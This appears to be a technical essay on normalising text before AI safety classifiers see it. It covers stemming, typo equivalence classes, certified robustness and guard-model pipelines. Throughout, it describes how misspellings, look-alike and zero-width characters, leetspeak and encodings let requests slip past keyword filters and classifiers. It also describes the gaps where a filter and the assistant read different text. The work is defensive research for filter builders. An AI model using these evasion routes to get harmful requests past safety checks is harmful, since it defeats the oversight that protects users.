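A spelling corrector tries to work out which word someone meant. A normaliser can instead group similar words and treat every word in a group alike. Search engines do this through stemming, which groups words that share a stem but have different endings. Stemming doesn't help with most misspellings, but researchers have built similar groups for typos, which make it possible to check a classifier against every misspelling of a given kind.

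### How the Porter stemmer works

Martin Porter published the standard English stemmer in 1980. The Snowball project, which distributes stemmers, reprints the stemmer's rules in *The Porter stemming algorithm*. Each rule replaces or removes a word ending, usually only if enough of the word would remain.

"Enough" depends on the word's measure, m, which counts how many times a vowel or run of vowels comes directly before a consonant or run of consonants. *Tree* has a measure of 0, *trouble* of 1 and *private* of 2. One rule deletes *-ement* if the remainder has a measure above 1. It turns *replacement* into *replac*, but leaves *cement* alone because only *c* would remain.

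The rules run in five steps. The first removes plurals, *-ed* and *-ing*. The next three shorten endings that turn one word into another, such as *-ization* and *-ness*, and the last tidies up final letters. If several endings in a set of rules fit a word, the stemmer tries only the longest.

| Word | What the rules do | Stem |
|---|---|---|
| *poisons* | Delete *-s* | *poison* |
| *poisoning* | Delete *-ing* | *poison* |
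| *poisonously* | Change *-y* to *-i*, then *-ousli* to *-ous*, then delete *-ous* | *poison* |
| *posioning* | Delete *-ing* | *posion* |

The stemmer removes the ending from *posioning* but does not detect or correct the misspelling, because its rules only change the ends of words. The result, *posion*, ends in *-ion*, which a later rule deletes after an *s* or *t*, but only if the remainder has a measure above 1. Here the remainder is *pos*, which has a measure of 1, so the ending stays.

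The rules repair a few misspellings by accident. After deleting *-ing*, the stemmer reduces most double consonants to one, which turns *hopping* into *hop* and the misspelling *poisonning* into *poison*. When the error is in the ending itself, as in *poisonign*, no rule matches and the word stays unchanged.

A keyword filter that uses stems should stem its keywords and the requests with the same program, because implementations of the same algorithm can differ. According to Snowball, even the versions Porter distributed differed from the published algorithm in three small ways.

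### False matches and missed matches

Over-stemming gives words with different meanings the same stem. Porter's original rules produce these groups, among others:

| Words | Shared stem |
|---|---|
| *execute, execution, executive* | *execut* |
| *organ, organic, organization* | *organ* |
| *general, generate, generous* | *gener* |
| *new, news* | *new* |

If a keyword list contains *execution*, a filter that compares stems will also flag a question about an executive's salary. The groups can also depend on regional spelling. *Organisation* with an *s* becomes *organis*, so it isn't grouped with *organization*.

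Snowball's *The English (Porter2) stemming algorithm* describes Porter's later version, which includes a short list of exceptions. One of them stops *herring* from becoming *her*. Someone has to notice each error before adding an exception, and a safety filter's vocabulary will trigger errors that search users never reported.

The rules also fail to group some related words. *Explosion* and *explosive* both become *explos*, but *explode* becomes *explod*. *Knives* becomes *knive*, while *knife* stays as it is. A keyword list therefore still needs several entries for some words.

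Lemmatisation avoids many of these errors by looking words up in a dictionary and using grammar to choose between entries. It maps *knives* to *knife*, and it usually merges only the inflected forms of one word, so *execution* and *executive* remain separate. The right entry can depend on the sentence. *Saw* may be the past tense of *see* or a tool. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (Braga, Milanese and Pasi, 2025) gives the example of *leaves*, which may mean foliage or absences from work. But a lemmatiser's dictionary has no entry for *posioning*, so the lemmatiser can't connect it to *poison* either.

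Stemming and lemmatisation both discard information that may show what someone wants. Porter's rules turn *my dog was poisoned* into *my dog wa poison*, which contains every word of *poison my dog*. The original sentence probably comes from a worried owner. A lemmatiser would give *my dog be poison*, which is no clearer. Tense often distinguishes a report of something that happened from a plan to do it, and word class can distinguish a thing from an action, as with *a drug* and *was drugged*. A classifier given only stems has to infer these differences from the surrounding words.

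Stemming can also make different phrases identical, so *shooting stars* and *shoot stars* both become *shoot star*. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of text preparation for classifying court opinions, warns that stemming and lemmatisation merge phrases that a word-count model would otherwise keep apart. It recommends testing each step by removing it and measuring the classifier's performance on unseen texts.

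### What stemming adds to search

*Stemming and lemmatization* reports that neither method improves English search results by much on average. Each helps some queries a lot and harms others just as much, because the search engine finds more of the relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. Full lemmatisation brings at most very modest benefits.

Stemming helps much more in languages with more word forms, such as Finnish, German and Spanish, where European evaluations have repeatedly found it useful. The survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) notes that stemming does nothing for Chinese, whose words have only one form.

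A search engine can also tolerate irrelevant matches better than a keyword filter, because it can rank weak matches low on the page, where few people see them. A filter that blocks on any match blocks the weak ones too.

### Keyword lists, word counts and language models

Stemming makes most sense for a keyword list. If the list contains *poison*, the filter can also catch *poisoned* and *poisonous* without separate entries.

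Stemming can also help a word-count model, which treats each distinct string as a separate feature. If the training examples contain *poisoned* but not *poisoning*, the model learns nothing about *poisoning*. Stemming merges the two into one feature. This helps most when there is little training data, since a large collection will contain most forms of a word.

Braga and colleagues tested this on hateful and offensive tweets, training three simple classifiers on up to 3,000 examples. They removed common words such as *the* both with and without stemming, so comparing those versions isolates the effect of stemming. They did not include a version with no preparation. The scores are F1, averaged over the three classifiers.

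| Added to the removal of common words | Hateful tweets | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.7 | 75.6 |
| Porter stemmer | 49.5 | 75.7 |
| Lancaster stemmer | 49.4 | 75.9 |
| Snowball stemmer | 47.9 | 74.6 |
| Lemmatisation | 48.9 | 74.5 |

No method changed either score by much more than a point, and some scores fell. The scores for hateful tweets are about what guessing would achieve, so the offensive tweets are the better test. The best stemmer raised the score for offensive tweets by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

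Braga and colleagues also tried stemming with language models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models beat the traditional stemmers on only three of seven English datasets, partly because they sometimes gave the same word different stems in different texts, so its occurrences no longer matched.

Most current safety classifiers have less to gain from stemming because they are language models that read subword tokens. Their training text contains *poison*, *poisoned* and *poisoning* in many sentences, from which they have learned how the three words relate. Stemming replaces this familiar text with something like *the boy car be differ color*, which *Stemming and lemmatization* gives as the result for a sentence about the different colours of a boy's cars.

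*Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) trained BERT on tweets with and without lemmatisation, and lemmatisation always lowered its performance. BERT's original training on ordinary text may have contributed to the drop, as may the loss of information carried by word endings. The drop wasn't simply due to a mismatch between fine-tuning and test data, because this BERT was fine-tuned on lemmatised tweets.

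*Towards NLP with Deep Learning* (2019) reports that either method significantly improved the detection of offensive tweets by recurrent networks, an older type of neural network. These networks took whole words from a vocabulary built on the training tweets, so, like a word-count model, they had trouble with unseen word forms.

Developers of abuse detectors now often stem text for some kinds of model but not others. *Context Matters* (2025) stems text for its other text classifiers but not for BERT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on hate speech in Bangla, stems text for models built on word vectors but only lightly cleans it for a second group of models, to preserve context. Neither paper measures the effect of stemming, and no published test appears to measure it on a current safety classifier.

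A builder who has both a keyword list and a language-model classifier can therefore stem a copy of the request for the list and give the classifier the unstemmed text. Any spelling correction should come before stemming, because a corrector would treat a stem such as *theori* as a misspelling.

### Groups of words built for typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, applied the idea of equivalence classes to typos. They sorted 100,000 common English words into groups and chose the most frequent word in each group to represent it. Their normaliser replaces every word in a text with its group's representative. The classifier trains on these representatives and never sees the original words. If α is the normaliser and g the classifier, the answer for a text x is

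f(x) = g(α(x))

Jones and colleagues assumed that an attacker could change every word in a sentence once, by adding, deleting or substituting a letter or swapping two adjacent letters, but could not change a word's first or last letter. Under these rules, even *the movie was miserable* has 431,842,320 allowed versions, and the film reviews in one of their test sets average about 10⁹⁷.

A good set of groups needs both stability, the degree to which altered copies of a text produce the same output, and fidelity, the degree to which texts with different meanings keep different outputs. Either is easy to achieve alone, since replacing every word with *a* would give perfect stability and changing nothing would give perfect fidelity.

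Jones and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the words *at* and *aunt*. The typo *aut* could be *at* with an added *u* or *aunt* without its *n*. If *at* and *aunt* are in different groups, the normaliser assigns *aut* to the group of the more frequent word, *at*, so typing *aut* for *aunt* changes the output.

| Grouping | Effect of typos | Effect on correctly spelt words |
|---|---|---|
| All five words together | No typo changes the output | The classifier can't tell the five words apart |
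| Each word alone | Some typos of *aunt*, *abet* and *abrupt* come out as a different word | All five remain distinct |
| *at, aunt, abet* and *about, abrupt* | Only typos of *abet* can move to the other group | *at* and *about* remain distinct |

In the last grouping, *abot* could be a typo of *abet* or *about*. The normaliser assigns it to *about*, the more common word. This leaves a weakness only for the few sentences that contain *abet*.

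### Two ways to choose the groups

The simpler method prioritises stability. It links any two words that share a possible typo, then groups all words connected directly or indirectly by these links. Jones and colleagues call these connected-component encodings. *At* and *about* share no typo, but *at* shares *aet* with *abet*, and *abet* shares *abot* with *about*, so all three words are in the same group.

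The other method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every word alone. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination most improves a score, and stops when no merger would help:

score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much fidelity counts. Jones and colleagues used 0.3. Stability is the negative of this sum over all words:

sum of [frequency of the word × number of different outputs that its typos can produce]

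Fidelity falls when words share a group, and it falls most when several of them are common. For two words with frequencies a and b, their formula gives a loss of

2ab / (a + b)

Suppose *at* occurs 5,000 times in a million words, *about* 2,000 times and *abet* once. Merging *at* with *abet* loses about 2 units of fidelity, while merging *at* with *about* loses about 2,857, so the method strongly favours the first merger. After that merger, the classifier will treat both words as *at*, which is nearly always right.

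As in spelling correction, this reliance on frequency can cause a rare dangerous word to be replaced by a more common one. *Poison* and *potion* share the typo *posion*, and *potion* and *position* share *postion*, so the connected-component method puts all three words in one group. The most frequent word in the group replaces the others, so the classifier receives *poison* as *position* or an even more common word.

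Agglomerative clustering would do better here. In the earlier *posion* example, *poison* occurs 10 times in a million words, *potion* twice and *position* 200 times. If these were the only words, merging *poison* and *potion* would gain 1.4 points for stability and lose 1.0 for fidelity, so the method would merge them. Adding *position* would gain another 1.4 but lose 5.9, so *position* would stay separate. The classifier could then still receive *poison*, but it would also receive *poison* in place of *potion* in a harmless question about a video game.

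The builder of a safety filter could adjust the groups by hand. They could forbid mergers that involve the most important dangerous terms, or assign a shared typo such as *posion* to the dangerous word even if the alternative is more common. Each change would reduce stability somewhat or cause some false alarms, but the builder could choose where these problems occur.

### Checking every typo

Grouping words makes it practical to test all the allowed typos, even when a sentence has too many misspelt versions to test one by one. The classifier receives only the normaliser's output, so it classifies all versions with the same output the same way, and each possible output needs to be tested only once.

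Because the normaliser handles each word separately, a sentence's possible outputs are easy to list. Suppose a sentence has ten words. Eight of them stay in their own group whatever the typo, and the other two can each end up in any of three groups. The sentence then has 3 × 3 = 9 possible outputs. If the classifier gives the right answer for all nine, no allowed combination of typos can make it fail.

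With agglomerative groups, 66% of the film reviews and 25% of the examples in the least stable of the six test sets had only one possible output. Most examples in both sets had fewer than nine. For the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 possible outputs, Jones and colleagues skipped the check and counted the classifier as wrong.

When a corrector uses context, a typo in one word can change how it corrects another. A tester therefore can't check each word separately, but has to search through misspelt sentences and may miss one that makes the system fail. The search can reveal a weakness, but finding none doesn't show that the system is safe.

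The exhaustive check also protects against repeated attempts at evasion, because if a request passes it, none of the allowed typos changes its classification.

### Accuracy with and without typos

Jones and colleagues tested BERT on six language tasks. In one, BERT judged whether a film review was positive. In the others, it compared pairs of texts to decide, for example, whether two questions meant the same thing or whether one sentence followed from another. For the spelling corrector in the comparison, they used the version of Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser that replaces unknown words with *a*.

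| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under a limited search | Accuracy against all allowed typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | Not practical to compute |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not practical to compute |
| Connected-component groups and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agglomerative groups and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The agglomerative groups had 73.4% accuracy, and the corrector had 35.3%, against an attack that tried a few typos per word and kept the five most promising versions of the sentence at each stage. The groups' accuracy was 71.3% against every allowed combination of typos, which is a much stronger attack. The corrector's accuracy against that attack is probably far lower than 35.3%.

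The groups also did better against the smaller attack that Pruthi and colleagues designed the recogniser to handle. With one typo in a film review, the recogniser kept BERT's accuracy at 75.0%. The agglomerative groups guaranteed 80.7% accuracy even with a typo in every word.

However, the score on text without typos dropped from 86.2% to 76.1%. Most of that drop also occurred with the spelling corrector, which scored only 2.1 points higher than the agglomerative groups on the same text.

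The loss depended on the task. Accuracy on clean text fell from 93.8% to 83.1% for film reviews, but from 84.6% to 69.1% on the larger of two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On the smaller test, the guaranteed accuracy was 49.8%, about chance. Film reviews probably lost less because the verdict of a review rarely depends on a single word, while the answer to a test of this kind more often does.

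Nobody appears to have tested robust encodings on a safety classifier. A loss of ten points on clean text would be hard to accept in a classifier that screens requests to an AI assistant, because most requests are harmless and the false alarms would affect ordinary users.

### Shuffled letters cost less

In a separate test, Jones and colleagues let the attacker rearrange the letters between a word's first and last in any order, but make no other changes. A limited search of these rearrangements reduced BERT's average accuracy to 15.7%. With connected-component groups, average accuracy was 81.4% both on clean text and against every possible rearrangement, 4.8 points below BERT's normal score.

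The groups work better here because rearrangement doesn't create chains. If two words can be shuffled into the same string, they contain the same letters, so they can also be shuffled into each other. Single edits do create chains, such as the one that links *at* to *about* through *abet*.

Each group therefore has a key made of the first letter, the sorted inner letters and the last letter, so the key for *poison* is *p-ioos-n*. This key is equivalent to the input of Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser. Some pairs of real words, such as *united* and *untied*, share a key, but most words keep their own group.

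A keyword filter could combine this key with stemming. Porter's rules reduce *posioning* to *posion*, and the key then matches it to *poison*. Neither step alone would catch *posioning* if the list contains only *poison*. The combination would still miss *poisn*, which is missing a letter.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The main guarantee covers one edit per word. Someone who makes two edits to the same word may move it to any group, or turn it into a string that isn't a typo of any listed word. The normaliser replaces such strings with BERT's symbol for a hidden word. It does the same to a correctly spelt drug name that is neither on the list nor one edit from a listed word.

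The first and last letters must also stay the same, so the guarantee does not cover *oison* or *poisom*. Researchers often make this assumption because readers recognise a word more easily when its outer letters are intact. But an evader only needs the assistant to understand the word.

Finally, the edits can involve only ordinary letters, not digits, look-alikes, invisible characters or inserted spaces. Earlier stages of a normaliser can remove some of these, for example by replacing a Cyrillic о with a Latin one before the words are grouped. The guarantee then applies only to text that those stages have repaired correctly. If they turn *l3mon* into *lemon*, the guarantee still holds, but a wrong guess may use up the one edit that the groups allow for.

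Even within these limits, 71.3% is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right under every allowed typo, not the share of misspelt versions of any one request that it gets right. For each of the remaining examples, either at least one allowed typo makes the classifier wrong or it was wrong without any typo. The share could be quite different for harmful requests.

### Guarantees since 2020

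Later researchers have sought guarantees from the classifier itself instead of from groups of words. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) limit how much one edit can change the classifier's scores. They count an insertion, deletion or substitution anywhere in the text as one edit, with no exception for a word's first and last letters. Swapping two adjacent characters counts as two edits.

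For a given text, let the margin be the difference between the score of the correct class and that of another class. If each edit can change this margin by at most G, the classifier is safe for at least

k = margin / G, rounded down

edits against that class. The smallest k over all the other classes gives the guarantee. With a margin of 2.5 and a G of 1, no two edits can change the answer. (A margin of exactly zero would be a tie, which is why the guarantee needs care when the division leaves no remainder.)

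The researchers calculate a limit for each layer of the network and multiply these to get G. They also train the network to keep G low. Checking a text then takes a single run of the classifier, which makes the method about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method guaranteed that the classifier would label 38.80% of articles correctly after any one edit, and 13.93% after any two. These are lower limits, so the classifier may resist edits in more of the articles. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 71.3%, because the tasks and the allowed edits differ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow edits in more places, but only one or two in the whole text, whereas Jones and colleagues allow one in every word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method also works only for a fairly simple kind of character-level convolutional network, not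 for the language models in most current safety classifiers.

*AdaptDel* (2025) makes many copies of a text, randomly deletes different parts of each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few places, many of the copies won't contain the changes. Guarantees based on random deletion are statistical, because they rely on a sample of the possible deletions, but they don't require a particular kind of network.

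*AdaptDel* counts edits to the token sequence. Tao and colleagues found that with a subword tokeniser, one changed letter can alter several tokens. A guarantee against three token edits might therefore cover only one typo. Random deletion may also remove the one word that makes a request dangerous, which would help someone who includes one harmful detail in a long, otherwise harmless question, even if they misspell nothing.

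## Where in the system to normalise

Developers have to decide whether to run the normaliser on the classifier's training examples, on live requests, or on both. They also have to decide whether the assistant receives the normalised request or the one the user typed.

### Training text or live text

The most thorough test of where to normalise is *DeBERTa-ConPara*, by Mady, Li and colleagues (October 2026). Their classifier detects AI-written text, not harmful requests. They trained it on about 1.5 million texts, half by people and half by AI, and tested it on 672,000 rows from RAID whose labels they never saw. RAID contains texts in their original form and in eleven altered versions, with changes such as look-alike characters, zero-width spaces, misspellings and paraphrases.

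Mady and colleagues compared eight detectors, which differed in whether the training text was normalised, whether the live text was normalised, and whether the detector used 30 measurements of style, such as sentence length. The style measurements lowered detection by between 0.14 and 7.07 percentage points in all four combinations of training and live text, so the table shows only the detectors without them. Each figure in the table is the share of AI-written texts detected when the detector also flags 1% of human-written ones.

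| Training text | Live text | All versions | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The detector that trained on normalised text missed nearly all the disguised texts when they arrived raw. Normalising the live text brought detection back to the level for unaltered text, because the normaliser restored the original wording. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but the last figure comes from the detector that trained on raw text.)

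Detection hardly changed on the other ten versions, including the unaltered one and the paraphrases. For the detector trained on raw text, normalising live text lowered detection by only 0.09 to 0.24 points on nine of the twelve versions. It made no measurable difference on two other collections, which contained no disguised characters.

### Why normalising the training text did harm

If a training set contains *the cat sat* in plain letters, with a Cyrillic а and with a zero-width space, normalisation makes the three rows identical and standard deduplication then keeps only one. In a sample of 1,892 RAID rows, this left 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%. The lost rows included every example of look-alikes, zero-width spaces and altered whitespace, so the detector did not learn to recognise text disguised in these ways.

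A detector trained on raw text learns from disguised and plain copies with the same label. It can therefore recognise many disguised texts without normalisation, as well as the plain text that a normaliser produces. Training on raw text and normalising live text partly substitute for each other. Without the style measurements, normalising live text added 15.0 points to overall detection after training on normalised text, but only 2.8 after training on raw text.

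The evidence on normalising live text is stronger than the evidence on normalising training text. Mady and colleagues compared raw and normalised live text on the same trained detector, so nothing else could explain the difference. Comparing training texts required separate training runs, and three runs of one configuration with different random starting points varied by 10.68 points. The two-point advantage of raw training when the live text is normalised could therefore be chance. When the live text is raw, the advantage is 14 to 18 points, which is less likely to be chance. The detectors trained on normalised text also had about 35% fewer RAID training rows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of a smaller training set.

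Mady and colleagues found that normalising live text also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses a language model's word probabilities and needs no training on labelled examples. They measured how often a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Normalisation raised this from 60% to 88% for texts with zero-width spaces, and from 68% to 87% for texts with look-alike characters.

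A safety classifier may gain more or less than these detectors did, because a harmful request may depend on one word, while a detector of AI writing can draw on style throughout a long document. But look-alikes break up words for both, and normalising the training set would remove disguised examples in either case. *Baszta* already uses the arrangement that did best here. Its developers included look-alikes and leetspeak in the training data, and they normalise live text.

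This arrangement suits a normaliser that returns ordinary text. With a stemmer or the word groups that Jones and colleagues built, the builder also has to normalise the training text. If some training examples are disguised, the builder can keep the raw copies and add normalised ones, so the classifier learns from both.

### Standard form before checking

Software security has an older rule that a program should put an input in standard form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that do the check first. Its example is a program that should open files only in a folder called */safe_dir/*. The program checks that the path starts with that name and then works out which location the path refers to. The path */safe_dir/../* passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads out of the permitted folder.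 If the program worked out the location first, the check would catch this.

A builder would make the same mistake by checking a request against a keyword list before normalising it. The list would not match *pоison* with a Cyrillic о, and the normaliser would then change it to *poison* before passing it to the assistant.

MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. In web addresses, *%25* stands for a percent sign and *%41* for the letter A. Decoding *%2541* once gives *%41*, and decoding it again gives *A*. If a filter decodes once and a later component decodes again, that component reads something the filter never checked. NFKC doesn't have this problem, because a second pass changes nothing, but a normaliser that also undoes encodings can. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* decodes seven kinds of encoding, including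 Base64 and the codes that web pages use for special characters, before it looks for suspicious patterns. Anyone building such a filter has to make sure that no later component decodes the text further.

MITRE's corrected program uses the same path that passed its check. A safety filter can normalise text before classifying it and still lack this protection if the classifier reads the normalised text while the assistant reads the original.

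### When the filter and the assistant read different texts

A wrong spelling correction can make the classifier's text diverge from the assistant's. If the corrector turns *posion* into *position*, the classifier receives a harmless question, but the assistant receives *posion* and may well interpret it as *poison*.

Deletion can have the same effect. If a normaliser removes everything outside ASCII, and a request contains one English sentence and one Russian sentence, the classifier receives only the English one while the assistant still receives both.

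Even without a normaliser, the classifier and the assistant can process different text, because their tokenisers may differ. One might drop a zero-width space that the other keeps. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, recommends testing whether both tokenisers handle invisible characters, direction marks and look-alike characters the same way. It also argues that safety checks after tokenisation start too late, because evidence in the original characters may already be lost.

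How much this matters depends on which disguised requests the assistant can understand. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) altered 300 harmful requests in six ways and gave all the versions to five small models. A judge model labelled most of the replies, distinguishing those that misunderstood the request from those that understood and refused it.

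The models read requests with invisible characters almost as well as plain ones, and look-alike characters caused only slightly more misreadings. Leetspeak caused many more, and encoded text caused the most. The models gave far fewer harmful answers to leetspeak and encoded requests, but mostly because they had misread them. Counting only harmful answers would have made this look like better safety.

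These results probably understate what current assistants can read, because all five models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. For the hardest disguises, the judge also reported misunderstandings more often than a human checker did. Maddula did not include harmless requests, so the study can't establish whether the models have the same trouble with altered text in general. Some altered forms added emoji or a new sentence frame, which makes it hard to attribute the confusion to one change.

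Even so, the disguises that these small models read most easily are the ones a normaliser can repair most reliably. A builder who doesn't normalise invisible characters and look-alikes therefore saves little and gives evaders an easy route. Ignoring leetspeak because some assistants can't read it would be risky, since switching to a better assistant later would make more disguises usable.

### Which version to score and which to pass on

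There are three practical ways to connect the normaliser, the classifier and the assistant.

| Arrangement | Lost meaning | Delay | False alarms | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the repaired text and pass it on | Wrong repairs reach the assistant | One classifier run | Harmless text that a repair makes look harmful | Requests that the classifier misjudges after repair |
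| Score the repaired text and pass on the original | None for the assistant | One classifier run | The same | The same, plus harmful words that a wrong repair hides |
| Score both versions and pass on the original | None for the assistant | Up to two classifier runs | Harmless text that looks harmful in either version | Requests that look harmless in both versions |

**Passing on the repaired text** means that the filter and the assistant read the same words. If the normaliser turns *posion* into *position*, the assistant also reads *position* and answers a harmless question. But every unnecessary change also affects the user. If someone asked for help with proofreading, the assistant would receive an essay in which the normaliser had already corrected the mistakes. A programmer who asks why a line of code fails might get no useful answer if the cause was a Cyrillic letter that the normaliser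 had replaced.

Passing the repaired text to the assistant is also a safety risk, because the repair may help the assistant understand a harmful request that the classifier missed. This matters most for leetspeak, which confused the models in Maddula's study but which a normaliser can often turn back into plain English.

The gateway in *enclawed* (2026), which passes text to a personal AI assistant, limits the damage by making only a few kinds of change. It deletes zero-width characters and marks that override text direction, and replaces old control codes with a visible symbol, but does not correct spelling. However, it deletes zero-width joiners and non-joiners everywhere, which would damage Persian text and some emoji.

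The same gateway inserts a zero-width character to stop untrusted text from closing a quoted block of code early. A second normaliser that later deleted all zero-width characters would undo this protection. A builder combining two such tools has to check that neither removes what the other adds.

**Passing on the original** preserves everything the user wrote, so proofreading and code work normally. The classifier runs only once, on the repaired text. This is reasonable if the normaliser makes only reliable repairs, such as deleting a zero-width space inside an English word. It becomes dangerous when the normaliser guesses, because a wrong guess can remove evidence before the text reaches the classifier.

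**Scoring both versions** protects against many of those wrong guesses. If g(x) is the classifier's score for a text x and n(x) is the normaliser's output, the combined score is

s(x) = max(g(x), g(n(x)))

The repaired version can raise the score but never lower it, so at a given threshold the filter flags every request that it would have flagged from either version alone. For example, if the classifier recognises *posion*, the filter will still flag the request even when the normaliser changes the word to *position*.

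*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) applies the same principle to an AI system that reads security logs. Its first filter normalises each line and checks it for known signs of attack. The filter can block a line but can't approve one, so a line without those signs still goes on to the next check.

Keeping the higher score does not help if the classifier rates both versions as harmless. That happens when it doesn't recognise *posion* and the normaliser changes the word to *position*. Scoring more than one possible correction would help, but each extra version adds time and can cause false alarms.

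### What scoring twice costs

Checking the normalised text as well as the original can add false alarms, but only among requests that the normaliser changes. If it changes 300 of 10,000 harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those only in their normalised form, the filter raises 15 more false alarms.

The builder can then raise the threshold to restore the earlier false-positive rate, but the filter may miss some harmful requests that it used to catch, including undisguised ones. A fair test therefore compares the arrangements at the same false-positive rate, not at the same threshold.

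Scoring both the original and the normalised text requires a second classifier run only if the normaliser has changed the text. This would add about 3% to the number of runs with Shill and Nandi's small look-alike table and about 15% with their large one, judging by how often each table changed untampered documents. A spelling corrector would add more, because typing errors are common in real requests.

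For requests that need a second run, the delay depends on the classifier. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports 92.4 milliseconds for the larger of its two models and 19.3 for the smaller, for a 512-token text on a data-centre graphics processor. Running the larger model twice in a row would take about 185 milliseconds. Running both checks at once would avoid most of the extra delay but need more computing capacity.

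A second run takes more time and compute when the classifier reasons at length. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends its reasoning model for cases where speed matters less than accurate labels with explanations. A builder could run a small classifier on both versions first and use the reasoning model only when one of them looks suspicious. However, any request the small classifier missed would then never reach the reasoning model.

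Keeping both versions also helps investigate failures. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends logging which characters the normaliser removed or replaced, and raising an alert if the original contained control or formatting characters that are missing from the normalised copy. Such alerts need exceptions in a system that accepts Persian or emoji, because both legitimately use some formatting characters.

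A builder can also treat reliable repairs and guesses differently. For example, the assistant can receive text with stray control codes removed, while the results of spelling correction and leetspeak reversal go only to the classifier. This keeps the most harmful mistakes out of the user's conversation. If the classifier scores the text both with and without these corrections, a wrong guess can't hide something it would otherwise have flagged.

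### What guard models state about their input

The documentation of current guard models, which screen text for an assistant, gives builders little help with these choices. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, detects attempts to override an assistant's instructions, whether or not the request itself is harmful. Its model card describes a tokeniser modified to resist inserted spaces and words broken into fragments, but does not mention look-alike or invisible characters, or recommend normalising the input.

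The card reports that recall in English, at a 1% false-positive rate, rose from 21.2% in the first version to 97.5%. But it attributes the improvement to a new training objective and doesn't measure the tokeniser's contribution. It also warns that attackers may develop ways around the model.

Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, doesn't mention normalisation either. It describes the output as a label, "benign" or "malicious", but its sample code also returns a score between 0 and 1. A builder needs this score to keep the higher of two results.

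The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail how Alibaba trained the version that writes out its verdict. The training set had more than 1.19 million examples, including pairs of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, so that the model would not learn to treat an ordinary verb as a warning sign. The developers also translated examples into 15 more languages. The report describes no normaliser and no change to the tokeniser. The model card for *Halo4B guard alpha v1*, which uses an extended form of Qwen3Guard's harm categories, lists look-alikes, leetspeak and spacing noise among the attacks that the release patches.

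*Reflex-Guard* (2026), a research system, looks for encoded passages and decodes them before classification, because its classifier can't detect them reliably otherwise. It finds Base64, an encoding that uses ordinary letters and digits, by checking four characters at a time. The rule as stated in the paper would also match any English word of four letters or more, so the later stages have to handle many false matches.

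*Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates every non-English request into English before classifying it. This allows one English classifier to cover more than 100 languages, but a mistranslation can hide or create a harmful meaning. If the assistant still receives the request in its original language, the filter classifies a different text from the one the assistant answers.

Developers can also tell a language-model filter to look for disguised text, instead of adding a separate normaliser. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, an extra check with such instructions raised detection from 25% to 95% for look-alike characters and from 40% to 100% for zero-width characters. Those attacks were hidden in log entries, so the figures may not apply to requests people type to an assistant.

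When the documentation doesn't mention normalisation, a builder can test for it by sending the same word to the guard model with and without a zero-width space and comparing the tokens and scores. Normalisation also affects whether a request fits within the model's length limit. Llama Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*'s tests on three other models, look-alikes multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 to 4.1. At that rate, a disguised request of 200 ordinary tokens would no longer fit in one segment, and the split could separate a telling word from the rest of its sentence. Normalising the whole request before splitting it avoids this.

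## Training on noisy text, reading characters directly, and flagging odd spelling

Any normaliser will miss some misspellings and change others to the wrong word. A builder can prepare for this by training the classifier on altered text, choosing a classifier that reads characters instead of subword tokens, or treating odd spelling as a warning sign. All three methods can be used with a normaliser.

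### Training on altered text

The builder copies some of the training examples, alters the spelling in the copies and keeps the labels. A classifier trained on enough of these copies can learn that *you* followed by *neg* may mean *young*. This training helps with misspellings that a normaliser does not correct, and it avoids wrong corrections because nothing rewrites the live text.

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) altered 30% of its detector's training samples, changing about a tenth of the characters in each. The training data for the guard model *AprielGuard* (2025) includes typing errors and leetspeak, but also paraphrases and reordered sentences, which spelling correction could not undo.

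In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) measured the effect of altering abusive Wikipedia comments. They used a simple word-count model to list 50,000 words associated with abuse. Wherever one of these words appeared in a test comment, they scrambled its inner letters, inserted look-alike characters or replaced it with the most similar word in a dictionary. They also tested distractors, harmless phrases from the comment repeated at its end. Ratings by ten people showed no significant difference in toxicity between original and altered comments.

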